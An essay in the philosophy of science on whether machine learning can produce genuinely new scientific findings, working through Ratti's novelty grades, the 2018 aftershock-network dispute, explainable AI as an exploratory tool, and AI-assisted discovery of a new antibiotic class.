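Engineers make further choices before training, such as the layout of the network and the starting values of its weights. These *inductive biases* steer training towards certain solutions. If the biases reflect what scientists already believe, the model's predictions might only repeat those beliefs.

Champion answers that nobody can tell in advance how much a particular bias limits discovery. Some researchers build strong theoretical constraints into their models while others leave most of the structure open, and experiments are needed to find out which works better. She adds that people can know some features of a phenomenon and still miss the ones that a theory of it needs.

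A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters all along a DNA sequence. This builds in the assumption that a short pattern can matter wherever it occurs, but leaves open which patterns matter. The design can also rule out discoveries. If each prediction uses only 1,000 letters of DNA, the network can't learn the effect of an enhancer 100,000 letters away. Whether an assumption does harm therefore depends on which part of the theory is wrong.

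### Interpreting results with old concepts

Champion's reconstruction focuses on the design of models, but Ratti's argument also depends on what biologists do with the findings. Even if labels and inductive biases allow for many new findings, biologists still have to interpret them and decide whether to believe them.

The discovery of introns counts against the claim that interpretation with existing concepts prevents N3. Biologists described the loops they saw under the microscope in terms they already had, such as DNA, RNA and the pairing of the two. They could still form new concepts, because the old ones allowed them to see that something did not fit. If the need for existing concepts ruled out N3 for machine learning, it would also rule out N3 for microscopy, and biologists could never have formed the concept of an intron.

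Ratti could reply that biologists, not the microscope, changed the concepts in 1977, and that machine learning likewise cannot change them *by itself*. This claim is easier to defend, and it fits his argument in *Phronesis and Automated Science* that machine learning in biology depends on human judgement. But it is weaker than the claim that machine learning cannot lead to conceptual change. Champion complains that philosophers often conflate the goal of automating science with the goal of advancing it. She thinks they should judge what people and machines achieve together.

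A network could also group DNA sequences in a way that matches no human concept. Humphreys worries that machines may represent phenomena in ways people cannot translate into their own scientific terms. Ratti denies that this means scientists are losing control, but he accepts that features a network constructs are harder to follow than those an expert chooses, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex in psychiatry. On his three grades, an untranslated grouping is not yet N3, however strange it is, because no biologist has changed a concept. The obstacle is translation, which better methods for analysing networks might make easier.

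### Judging an unexpected output

The aftershock network also casts doubt on the claim that N2 is possible only in principle. Researchers could compare its predictions with the places where aftershocks had occurred, so they did not have to ask whether the predictions agreed with existing theory.

Biologists can often do something similar. In the imaginary example of the protein that switches genes off, they could remove the second protein from living cells and measure whether the genes became active again. They would need theory to trust this experiment, including theory about how their instruments detect RNA. But the prediction does not challenge that theory, so the result could contradict what they believe about the protein.

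Ratti's point about reliability applies better to the earlier decision of whether to run the experiment. A laboratory that can test only a few unexpected predictions will probably choose those that make sense given accepted mechanisms, so many candidates for N2 would go untested. This is a good reason to expect N2 to be rare, but it depends on the cost of experiments and how laboratories choose them, and both can change.

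### Building a model without knowing the biology

Philosophers have long asked whether scientists can do their work without assuming the theories of their field. An activity that depends on such theories is *theory-laden*. Most philosophers who discuss machine learning consider it theory-laden throughout. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning, as a formal method of induction, needs conceptual or theoretical resources to draw any inference.

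Termine and colleagues agree that scientists need the theory of their field to use a machine-learning model, but deny that anyone needs it to build one. They compare networks with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. Three equations describe how people move between these groups. Modellers choose the groups and equations based on what they know about infection, and use data mainly to estimate two rates.

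Termine and colleagues call a step in building a model *theory-indifferent* if people can carry it out without the theory of the field. Gradient descent is such a step, because it adjusts the weights of a network in the same way whether the data describe tumours or share prices. Termine and colleagues imagine an engineer who has built a network to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The engineer could retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. People may still choose to use the theory of the field, as the developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, did when they planned its layout around the stages of protein folding.

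A model can still contain theory that nobody used in building it. Termine and colleagues call this *theory-infection*. For example, early classifiers in cancer genomics gave each mutation a score between 0 and 1, and engineers usually chose the threshold for "cancer-causing" on technical grounds. But the distinction between cancer-causing and harmless mutations came from biology and entered the classifier through the training data.

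Termine and colleagues disagree with Andrews less than it seems, because they do not count statistics or engineering knowledge as theory. They also measure success by accuracy on new data that resemble the training data. They acknowledge that some researchers expect models to perform better on unfamiliar data if engineers build in knowledge of the field. Their claim is therefore weakest for unfamiliar cases, which are often where scientists hope to find something new.

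On this account, novelty is still limited, but the limit has a different source. Termine and colleagues cite Ratti's 2020 paper to support the view that a model is irrelevant to a science until people interpret it in that science's terms. Ratti can therefore keep his conclusion about N1, but he has to base it on the data and the use of the model rather than on how engineers build it. Termine and colleagues describe theory-infection as asymptomatic because the inherited theory plays no part in setting the weights. But the inherited theory does limit novelty, since a classifier trained with two labels can sort mutations only into those two classes and can't propose a third.

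### Genomic models in 2026

Much of the training of the newest genomic models uses no labels. Engineers train the models on long DNA sequences, roughly as they train language models on text, then adapt them to particular tasks. Biologists hope these models will help them understand the 98% of the human genome that does not code for proteins, whose functions are mostly unknown.

Orvieto (2026) answers the question in the title *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?* with "Perhaps not yet". Part of the evidence is a 2025 study by Ziqi Tang and colleagues, who tested whether the internal representations of pretrained DNA models help predict how cells regulate DNA and RNA. They found no substantial advantage over machine-learning methods from the previous decade. Orvieto thinks one reason may be that most large models use the transformer, a design developed for text.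 It suits DNA poorly, since much of the genome consists of repeats and fragments from other species. Orvieto's laboratory is developing alternatives, but so far these have brought only minor improvements on biological tests.

This agrees with Ratti's conclusion but gives little support to his reasons. Tang and colleagues measured how well models predict, not how new their results are. A model might find an unknown pattern without predicting better than its predecessors, or predict much better using only familiar patterns. Ratti and Orvieto also disagree about what holds discovery back. Ratti attributes it to the role of existing theory in labelling, interpreting and judging, which would remain even if the models improved. Orvieto blames unsuitable designs and a lack of demanding tests, and expects later systems to make discoveries. The models that Tang and colleagues tested are now old by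 the standards of the field.

A case of N2 in genomics would settle part of this disagreement. A machine-learning model would have to make a prediction that conflicts with an accepted mechanism, experiments would have to confirm it, and biologists would have to revise their own models as a result. Orvieto reports no such case. A single case would refute the claim that N2 is possible only in principle, even if people designed and ran every experiment. It would not refute the claim about N3, because biologists could revise the mechanism without changing any concept in the store.

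## Other ways a prediction can be new

Ratti's scale puts a change of concepts (N3) at the top and an extension of existing theory (N1) at the bottom. Champion denies that an extension is always the weaker result. An extension may transform what scientists know about one phenomenon, while a new concept may change many parts of a science only slightly. Several other measures of novelty do not require new concepts.

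### Facts that nobody used

Long before machine learning, philosophers of science asked what makes a prediction new. They wanted to explain why a successful prediction seems to support a theory more than a fact that the theorist built it to fit. On the simplest account, a prediction is new only if scientists did not know the predicted fact when the theory appeared. Mercury's orbit is a problem for this account. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists still took this as strong evidence, seemingly because he had not adjusted the theory to fit it. Philosophers call a fact *use novel* if the theory implies it but the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

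Published papers seldom record everything a theorist used, so in 1982 the philosopher Michael Gardner proposed judging novelty only by what the theorist knew. Mercury's orbit fails this stricter test because Einstein knew about its shift.

Boge counts a neural network's prediction as use novel if information about the predicted phenomenon played no part in defining or training the model. One of his examples is a small network that was trained on the text of scientific papers and ranked materials by how likely they were to turn heat into electricity. In tests, the network used only papers from before a certain date, and scientists discovered between about 20% and 45% of its top 50 candidates over the following 3 to 18 years. Boge thinks less of predictions that only identify another case of a known type, such as those of a network that found four new pulsars.

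Champion objects that the papers already contained a lot of theory about materials, and that Boge's measure does not count what came in with the data. Use novelty can also show that a method is reliable without showing that its results matter. For example, on a loose reading, a digit-recognition model makes a use-novel prediction whenever it classifies an image of a digit that was not in its training data, though nobody learns anything about the world from the prediction.

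### Surprise and uncertainty

Champion instead considers how a result affects the people who receive it. A result causes *surprise* if it changes experts' expectations of how useful an idea will be.

The example comes from quantum optics, where Krenn and colleagues used a search algorithm in 2017 to design experiments from crystals, beam splitters and prisms. They wanted designs that produce entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked in ways that describing each photon separately cannot capture. The dimension of the entanglement is, roughly, the number of different values involved in the link. The search could use only two crystals, and the researchers believed that each produced pairs entangled in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9. One design reached ten dimensions. When they examined it, they found an event they had not counted, in which both crystals fire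 together and the paths of the photons combine.

Physicists had known the technique since 1991 but had not used it to produce entanglement of this kind. Krenn and colleagues later described it with a new concept, "entanglement by path identity", and applied it to other experiments. The algorithm only rearranged familiar parts and learned nothing from data, so this isn't a case of machine learning. But it shows that a search through old components can lead people to a new concept, as the microscope led them to the concept of introns.

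A result can surprise experts only if they had a firm expectation. Without one, it can still reduce their uncertainty about whether an idea is useful, which Champion calls *blindness reduction*. Suppose seismologists wonder how many points a new measure of stress would add to a forecast's score out of 100. If they expected one or two points and find 15, they are surprised. If they thought anything from 0 to 30 equally likely and can now narrow this to between 13 and 17, their best guess is still 15, so they aren't surprised, but they now know the measure is worth studying.

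### Truths that nobody had considered

People can also be unaware of an idea. The philosopher Rik Peels calls someone *deeply ignorant* of a truth if they neither believe it, disbelieve it, nor suspend judgement about it. Champion argues that machine learning often ends such ignorance, because large datasets contain patterns that no one has thought of.

In 2024, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for unnoticed factors that predict whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. They trained a model on mug shots and other records from more than 50,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. To find out which facial features affected the predictions, they created pairs of artificial mug shots that looked as similar as possible but received very different predictions. They asked non-experts to describe the difference, so that the descriptions would depend as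 little as possible on prior knowledge. The non-experts said that the faces with better predicted chances of release looked well-groomed or "heavy-faced". A second group then rated real mug shots for these two features, and the ratings confirmed the pattern.

The economists also checked whether the pattern was new. The model's predictions fitted the judges' decisions better than all the visual traits from earlier research combined. Accounting for those traits and for a measure of what people already know but can't put into words only modestly reduced the predictions' value.

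The finding was new even though the training labels recorded only what each judge had decided. But it is a correlation, so judges may be responding to something else that goes with the two features, although the features do not seem to be simple stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or social class. Ludwig and Mullainathan planned a causal study to find out. Deep ignorance also depends on the person. A defence lawyer might have considered these features even though economists had not.

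### Learning without local theory

Champion's remaining measure concerns how much people rely on local theory to reach a result. *Local theory* picks out or explains the particular phenomenon under study, whereas background theory only indicates what kinds of property may matter. Biologists who measure the activity of every gene in a cell over time need background theory about genes and RNA, but no hypothesis about which gene controls which. A result is a candidate for strong novelty if people learn it from data without relying much on local theory.

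Chattopadhyay and colleagues classified galaxies in this way in 2019. Astronomers usually distinguish galaxies by a few quantities known to be informative, such as ratios between the strengths of certain lines in their spectra. The researchers instead combined 49 observable attributes into statistically independent components. They then sorted the galaxies into ten new classes using k-means clustering, which assigns each galaxy to the group whose average it most resembles, recalculates the averages and repeats.

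Andrews denies that machine learning can do without theory, and argues that treating theory-free inference as an ideal damages the science that relies on it. Champion can accept much of this, since the measure comes in degrees and excludes only local theory. For instance, the galaxy study assumes that weighted sums of the attributes capture what matters, and an astronomer might have a theoretical reason to assume this.

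A more serious difficulty is that k-means returns as many groups as a person asks for, even from data with no natural groups, so getting ten classes is not evidence that there are ten kinds of galaxy. Champion says that using such a method signals an *aim* to break with existing theory. Its use therefore indicates how open a study was to new results, not whether the study found any.

### The aftershock network

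Champion's example of blindness reduction is the 2018 aftershock network, which also shows how hard it can be to say what was new. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cubes with sides of 5 km. For each cube, they calculated six numbers describing how the main earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. The network received the sizes of these numbers and their negatives, and had six hidden layers of 50 units each. The labels covered aftershocks within about a year.

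The standard theory uses Coulomb failure stress, which combines the force that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other with the pressure that holds them together. For a typical fault, the theory predicts few aftershocks alongside the part that slipped and more beyond its ends, but the network predicted a higher risk within 10 km in every direction. The network scored 0.849 and the theory 0.583 at ranking the cubes around earthquakes the network had not seen, where guessing scores 0.5.

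Neither the network nor the theory was much use for identifying individual places where aftershocks would occur. Only 6% of the cubes the network flagged contained an aftershock, compared with 3% for the theory. DeVries and colleagues stressed the physics instead. They found their three quantities by comparing the network's forecast for an idealised fault with 40 candidate quantities. Each of the three explained more than 98% of the variation in that forecast. One was the sum of the absolute values of the six stress numbers.

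Their article also contained a sign that the network was unnecessary. The other two quantities, the maximum change in shear stress and a measure called the von Mises yield criterion, each scored about 0.847 without a network. The network, with its 13,451 adjustable numbers, scored about 0.002 higher.

### A model with two adjustable numbers

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a single unit. They gave it one stress quantity as input and trained its one weight and one bias. In another version, they replaced stress with the distance r from the fault and the average distance d by which its two sides had slipped, both in metres.

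| Forecast | Inputs | Numbers set by training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress | stress on faults parallel to the main one | – | 0.583 |
| Deep network | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Single unit | one stress quantity | 2 | 0.85 |
| Single unit | distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The formula for distance and slip fits on one line:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

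After a slip of 1 metre, a cube 10 km from the fault gets a score of 0.71, one at 24 km gets 0.5, and one at 50 km gets 0.33. If the slip is four times as large, the distance at which the score is 0.5 doubles to 49 km. These scores are not real probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, whereas most cubes in the ground have none. Of the cubes that scored above 0.5, only 5.4% contained an aftershock.

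Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains why so little is needed. Seismologists have long known that aftershocks become rarer in a regular way with distance from the fault. Deep networks do best with images and similar data, but this one received only 12 numbers for one cube at a time, so it could not use the shape of the whole pattern.

Mignan also suspects that the Coulomb theory did badly because of how DeVries and colleagues calculated the stress. If one assumes that the main earthquake released all the stress in the region, the theory may also predict aftershocks on every side of the fault. He calls this speculation. Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, made the Coulomb calculations more realistic in other ways, such as by letting the orientation of nearby faults vary, but the theory still did worse than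 the alternatives. When they tested how well each method estimates the number of aftershocks, not just whether there are any, simple stress quantities did better than both the Coulomb theory and the formula for distance and slip. Stress therefore seems to carry some information that distance and slip do not.

### What was new, and who deserves the credit

Seismologists had reason to doubt the Coulomb theory even without the network. Mignan and Broccardo report that the team behind the network had already reached a score of about 0.85 with the same simple quantities in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (2017). That work may have surprised people who trusted the Coulomb theory, and it reduced uncertainty about where to look for a better one.

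Champion's case for the network depends on comparing it with existing theory, which did little better than guessing. The network reduced uncertainty much less when compared with the 2017 result. Mignan and Broccardo go further and conclude that the network has not yet provided any new insight.

A network that fails to beat a simple rule can still be informative, because its failure suggests that the simple rule may be enough. Before 2018, someone could have expected a flexible model with access to all six stress numbers to find a complicated pattern that no single quantity captures, but the network showed no sign of one. This is weak evidence that these inputs contain little more about where aftershocks occur, and Mignan and Broccardo note that scores seem to level off at 0.85 to 0.86. The evidence is weak because another design, especially one that processed neighbouring cubes together,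 might have done better.

One way to judge how much credit a network deserves is to ask what people would have known without it. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this by comparing their model with every trait that earlier researchers had identified. A comparison with the leading theory is not enough if that theory is weak. Earthquake researchers still run into this problem. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) cites the aftershock dispute as a warning, and reports that its own network's advantage over a linear model disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline for each area.

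The comparison also affects what the case shows about Ratti's argument. A supervised network's predictions can give scientists a reason to revise a theory, but in this case the reason was mostly one they already had.

### Explanation techniques as tools of exploration

The most useful step in the aftershock study was arguably the researchers' comparison with 40 stress quantities after training. *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) argues that scientists should credit such techniques separately from the models they explain, and describes three ways explaining a model can lead to new hypotheses.

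Explanation techniques can show which regularity a model has learned. Sullivan mentions heatmaps as a way to check whether a model is suitable, but Zednik and Boelsen think heatmaps can also reveal regularities that nobody knew about. If heatmaps for a melanoma classifier kept marking a feature that no dermatologist associates with cancer, that feature would be a candidate for a new warning sign. Zednik and Boelsen also reclassify Sullivan's link uncertainty as a kind of opacity, since someone who doesn't know which regularity a model follows can't answer a why-question about it. They admit that this is mostly a difference in terminology.

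Counterfactual explanations can suggest causes. For example, many overweight people never develop diabetes. Suppose the smallest changes that lower Deep Patient's predicted risk of diabetes combine weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. Researchers could then test whether excess weight causes diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen call such inferences insecure, because a change that alters the model's output may not alter anyone's health. For the network that relies on blood tests, the same method would suggest that having fewer tests prevents disease. Someone who knows the field therefore has to decide which suggestions are worth testing.

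Networks may also suggest how brains work. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues showed 118 photographs to people and to a network that recognises objects. For each of the 6,903 possible pairs, they measured how differently each layer of the network responded to the two photographs, and did the same for regions of the brain. Pairs that produced similar responses in the network tended to produce similar responses in the brain, and the order of the layers matched the order of the stages in human vision. The comparison also gave new evidence that the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the head, helps to categorise objects. These matches are evidence that the network and the brain represent the photographs similarly, but two systems can group photographs in the same way and still compute the groups differently.

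The published version of the argument, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), holds that explainable AI adds to the efficiency and scope of research "over and above machine learning itself". The aftershock study supports this, though it also showed how little the network was needed. The researchers matched the forecast to single stress quantities, which a physicist can study more easily than thousands of weights.

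### New, certain and understood

A result can be new and certain whether or not anyone understands it. A recent example comes from mathematics, though it does not refute Ratti, because a proof is not a prediction and his argument concerns biology. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein also confirmed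 a later version of 76,000 lines.

The proof was new, since nobody had found one in 167 years. Its conclusion need not have surprised anyone who already believed the hypothesis, but it replaced belief with certainty, and both versions provide that equally. They differ in how easily a person could understand them. Reading at one line a second without a break would take more than six months for the first version and 21 hours for the second. Even someone who read every line might not be able to say which ideas make the proof work or whether they would help with another problem, and the computer's check does not test for this understanding.

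## One prediction taken through every question: a new class of antibiotics

One study of antibiotics raises all four questions about a prediction. In *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, Wong and Collins (2023) summarise their team's research, published in *Nature*, which used neural networks to find a new *structural class*, a group of molecules that share a distinctive arrangement of atoms. New classes are valuable because bacteria that resist one drug often resist others like it.

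### From 39,312 compounds to two

The team tested whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether each killed three kinds of human cell. They trained graph neural networks on the results. Each network treats a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as lines between them. It repeatedly updates the numbers that describe each atom using those of its neighbours, then outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the compound works.

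The networks scored 12,076,365 other compounds. The researchers kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable chemical properties and little resemblance to known antibiotics. That left 3,646, about one in 3,300.

For 380 of these, the team looked for a *rationale*, a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its score. A search program deleted atoms and bonds and had the network score what remained. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, the program used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of deletions and returns most often to the promising ones. Suppose a molecule scores 0.9. If it still scores 0.85 without a side chain but only 0.1 without a certain ring, the search drops the chain and keeps the ring.

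Two molecules with the same rationale, compounds 1 and 2, worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including the hospital superbug MRSA. Compound 1 also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, one of them a difficult-to-treat thigh infection.

Wong and Collins say that their approach substantially raised the share of tested compounds that worked. A later study from Collins's laboratory gives a hit rate for networks trained on the same 39,312 compounds. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used them to choose 130 compounds, and 19 of these (14.6%) stopped the bacteria from growing. (Aarti Krishnan is not the philosopher Krishnan who criticised the demand for interpretability.)

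### Designing molecules instead of finding them

Compounds 1 and 2 were already for sale, and only their effect on bacteria was unknown. The largest digital libraries list about 10¹¹ molecules, but chemists estimate that 10⁶⁰ drug-like ones are possible. Krishnan and colleagues therefore used two programs that design molecules. One adds, swaps or deletes groups of atoms and passes only high-scoring versions to the next round. The other learns to turn molecules into lists of numbers and back, so researchers can get new molecules by giving it new numbers.

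The researchers first designed molecules around F1, a fragment that their networks linked to activity against gonorrhoea. They tried to make 27 of these molecules and succeeded with two. One of the two, NG1, killed the bacteria. For *S. aureus*, they used the programs to design molecules without a starting fragment. Six of the 22 they tested worked against it, including DN1. In mice, NG1 cut the number of gonorrhoea bacteria about a thousandfold, and DN1 cut the number of MRSA bacteria in skin wounds tenfold.

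The study's summary reports seven active compounds out of 24. This leaves out 16 designs built on a shortened version of another fragment, F2. Only one of those designs worked, and barely. Including them makes the total eight out of 40.

In AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025), Collins says his team and the non-profit Phare Bio are preparing the best candidates for further preclinical work. Another group, Köllen, Schuh and colleagues, designed antibiotics for bacteria whose outer membrane keeps many drugs out (*Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*, 2025). Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* (July 2026) describes researchers who combine generative models with physics simulations to design peptides (short chains of amino acids).

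Researchers are also still searching existing molecules. Nahas (2026), in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*, reports that a team used AI to sift through 6 million of them. The selected drug cleared an infection in a laboratory model of human tissue, and Breindl, in *Going after gonorrhea with artificial intelligence*, reports that the team's compounds also worked in mice. One AI-designed treatment has reached a patient, but it is a phage (a virus that attacks bacteria), not an antibiotic molecule. Bender (2026), in *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*, reports that the start-up Radical Numerics designed it for someone whose *E. coli* infection had resisted both antibiotics and available phages.

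### Verdicts on compounds 1 and 2

| Question | Verdict | Where accounts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions does the rationale answer? | what, and partly why; not how | Zednik wants reasons for people who act on a score; Babic and colleagues would accept good evidence that acting on it is justified |
| What would a full explanation be? | the whole calculation; the rationale is a local interpretation | Erasmus and colleagues count the calculation as an explanation; Räz does not |
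| Is the rationale faithful? | partly checked | sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different answers |
| Does a chemist understand the model? | enough to predict some scores | Lipton would count tacit skill; Khalifa asks for good grounds |
| Does the model help to explain the world? | it links structure to activity, but laboratory work showed how the compounds act | Sullivan stresses the link, Jensen the mechanism, Räz and Beisbart knowledge of the model |
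| How new is the result? | N1 | Ratti grades by changes to theory; Champion also counts other kinds of novelty |

### What the rationale explains

A chemist who decides which molecules to test is an executor in Zednik's scheme, and mainly needs to know why a molecule scored highly. The rationale answers a what-question, because it shows which atoms the score depends on. It also helps with the why-question, since a chemist can recognise the arrangement of those atoms and check whether real bacteria respond to molecules that contain it. Compounds 1 and 2 are evidence that they do, though two is a small sample.

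Wong and Collins's search only gives the network molecules and reads its scores, so it would work on any program that scores molecules. They write that they "opened" the black box, but the search doesn't show an engineer how the network represents the arrangement, so the how-question remains open. The where-question hardly matters here, because nobody needs to know which machine did the calculation.

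For a doctor who might one day prescribe compound 1, evidence that it is safe and works in people would matter more than any account of its score, as Babic and colleagues argued about paracetamol. The *Nature* study tested the compound in mice but not in people.

Erasmus and colleagues treat the network's whole calculation for a molecule as the full explanation of its score. The rationale interprets that explanation for one molecule, so it is a local interpretation. It is also a total interpretation if the original explanandum was the exact score, because the rationale explains only why the score was high.

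Their other distinction, between approximation and isomorphism, fits this case less well, because the rationale search leaves the network unchanged and simplifies only its input. A rationale therefore avoids Páez's objection to surrogates. It can still mislead, because a fragment's score may not show what the same atoms contribute inside a whole molecule.

The claim that molecules with this arrangement tend to score highly is more global than the rationale for one compound, because it covers many predictions. It is also easier to test, since anyone with the network can score more molecules that contain the arrangement.

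### Whether it is true of the network

The search tests sufficiency, because it keeps a fragment only if the network gives that fragment a large part of the original score. It does not test comprehensiveness, so it could miss a second arrangement that would by itself give the molecule a high score. Checking for one would require changing the rationale and leaving the rest of the molecule as it was.

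Removing atoms from a molecule is less of a problem than blacking out part of a scan, because what remains is a smaller graph that needs no filler. Some of the training compounds were also very small. But a fragment may still be unlike any complete molecule in the training data, which could make the network's score for it unreliable.

Krishnan and colleagues found that, for three major classes of existing antibiotics whose characteristic fragments chemists already know, the drugs' scores were associated with the scores of those fragments. This gives some support for using fragments in general, but does not show that the rationale for compounds 1 and 2 is complete.

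Their work with F2 instead tests whether a fragment that the network scores highly affects a compound's activity against bacteria. F2 contains a six-carbon ring with an oxygen atom bridging it. The researchers selected five designs with the whole fragment, but none was practical to make, so they shortened it. Only one of 16 compounds with the shortened version worked, compared with six of 12 purchased compounds that contained all of F2. If the two groups were equally likely to work, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

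Krishnan and colleagues conclude that keeping F2 whole is important for activity. That is plausible, but the 12 purchased compounds also differed from the 16 designed ones in the rest of their structure. A cleaner test would compare pairs of molecules that differ only in the F2 fragment.

### What a chemist can now predict

A chemist who knows the rationale can pass a simple forward-simulation test by predicting that a molecule with this arrangement will get a higher score than a similar one without it. The chemist can also suggest how to lower the score. The chemist will find it harder to predict which high-scoring molecules will fail against bacteria, since in the F2 results half of the purchased molecules with the complete fragment did nothing.

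Chemists learned more detailed rules by making variants. Krishnan and colleagues made 74 variants of NG1, mostly by changing two groups of atoms. Eight worked, but all more weakly than NG1. Tests of these 74 variants and a few purchased molecules showed that two chlorine atoms on a certain ring work better than one or none, and that neighbouring positions work better than separated ones. Tests of 19 DN1 variants showed that the molecule can still work if chemists replace its central ring, but not if they remove an acid group.

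Anyone can apply these rules without running a network. They come closer to de Regt's criterion than a rationale does, because a chemist can look at a new variant and see roughly what to expect. But they describe molecules and bacteria, and the chemists learned them from experiments, so someone could know all of them and still predict the network's scores poorly.

Researchers could test what the rationales add by giving some chemists the scores alone and others the scores with rationales, then asking both groups to predict the activity of untested molecules.

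### How the compounds kill bacteria

Different evidence reduced different parts of the link uncertainty. Growth tests on new compounds showed that high scores can indicate activity outside the training data. Tests on human cells addressed whether the compounds simply poison all cells. The mouse experiments showed that compound 1 can work in a living animal, but none of these tests shows how it works.

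Wong and Collins call their networks "mechanism agnostic" because the networks received no information about what the molecules bind to. Separate laboratory work found that compounds 1 and 2 disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy for their cells. Wong calls the evidence for this mechanism "pretty strong" in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*. The researchers don't know exactly how the arrangement of atoms that the compounds share causes the disruption.

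*Regina Barzilay and Jim Collins win Pritzker Prize* (Ouyang, 2026) describes how a model trained on 2,500 molecules led to an older antibiotic, halicin, which researchers had first studied as a possible diabetes drug. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls this "black-box" discovery and says it lacked a mechanistic explanation. As evidence, the review cites halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics, about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that score measures how unusual the molecule is, which has no bearing on whether anyone knows how it kills bacteria.

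According to the Broad Institute, halicin appears to work by a mechanism similar to that of the new class. So researchers learned much the same kind of thing about both drugs, although they had a rationale only for the newer one. This supports Sullivan's view that scientists can still understand a phenomenon when the model is opaque. It also supports Jensen, because the explanation of how each drug kills came from experiments, not the model.

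Räz and Beisbart's demand for knowledge of the model is more convincing when the question is about the *class*. A score indicates only how promising a molecule is, whereas chemists could learn from the rationale what two molecules had in common and where to look for more. Chemists might have noticed the shared arrangement by comparing active compounds, but they would not have known that the network's scores depended on it.

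Krishnan and colleagues exposed proteins from gonorrhoea bacteria to NG1 and found the strongest effect on LptA, which helps export material for the outer membrane. Treated bacteria also increased the activity of the LptA gene, and NG1 worked better when combined with an antibiotic that attacks the same membrane material. These results strongly suggest that LptA is NG1's main target. DN1 acts on membranes, but the researchers did not identify one specific target for it.

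### How new the class is

On Ratti's scale, compounds 1 and 2 are N1 because they add members to a family of drugs that disrupt energy gradients in bacteria, and biologists did not have to revise their account of those gradients or adopt a new concept. NG1 is also N1. No existing drug acts on LptA, but biologists had already proposed the protein as a target.

Generative design doesn't change the grade, because a molecule that no library lists can still act in a familiar way. It also doesn't guarantee an unusual structure. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* warns that generative models can repeat themselves and imitate their training data. Krishnan and colleagues therefore rejected any design with a similarity of 0.5 or more to any of 559 known antibacterial compounds. People set this requirement for structural novelty in advance, and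 the programs only had to meet it.

Champion would give the antibiotic study more credit than its grade suggests. The training labels recorded only whether bacteria grew, not which structures mattered or why. The networks used no theory of how antibiotics work, although the chemists used a good deal of chemical knowledge to filter the results. If nobody had considered the shared arrangement as a basis for antibiotics, the study also ended a case of deep ignorance.

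Ratti and Champion can both be right about this case, since they measure different things. The case gives some reason to doubt Ratti's claim that scientists judge unexpected outputs by existing theory. The team looked for molecules unlike known antibiotics, and a growth test could show that a molecule worked before anyone knew how. But an unusual antibiotic doesn't contradict any accepted mechanism, so the team never faced the kind of conflict that Ratti thinks would lead biologists to distrust a prediction.

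Any judgment of how much the networks contributed depends on what they are compared with, as it did for aftershocks. The microbiologist Lynn Silver, whose opinion accompanies Wong and Collins's summary, says that the system may well improve the odds of finding new classes "compared with random screening", but random screening is easy to beat. A search for molecules similar to known antibiotics would be an unfair comparison, because the team had ruled such molecules out. A better test would be to train a much simpler model on the same 39,312 compounds, apply the same filters, and count how many of its choices stop bacteria from growing.
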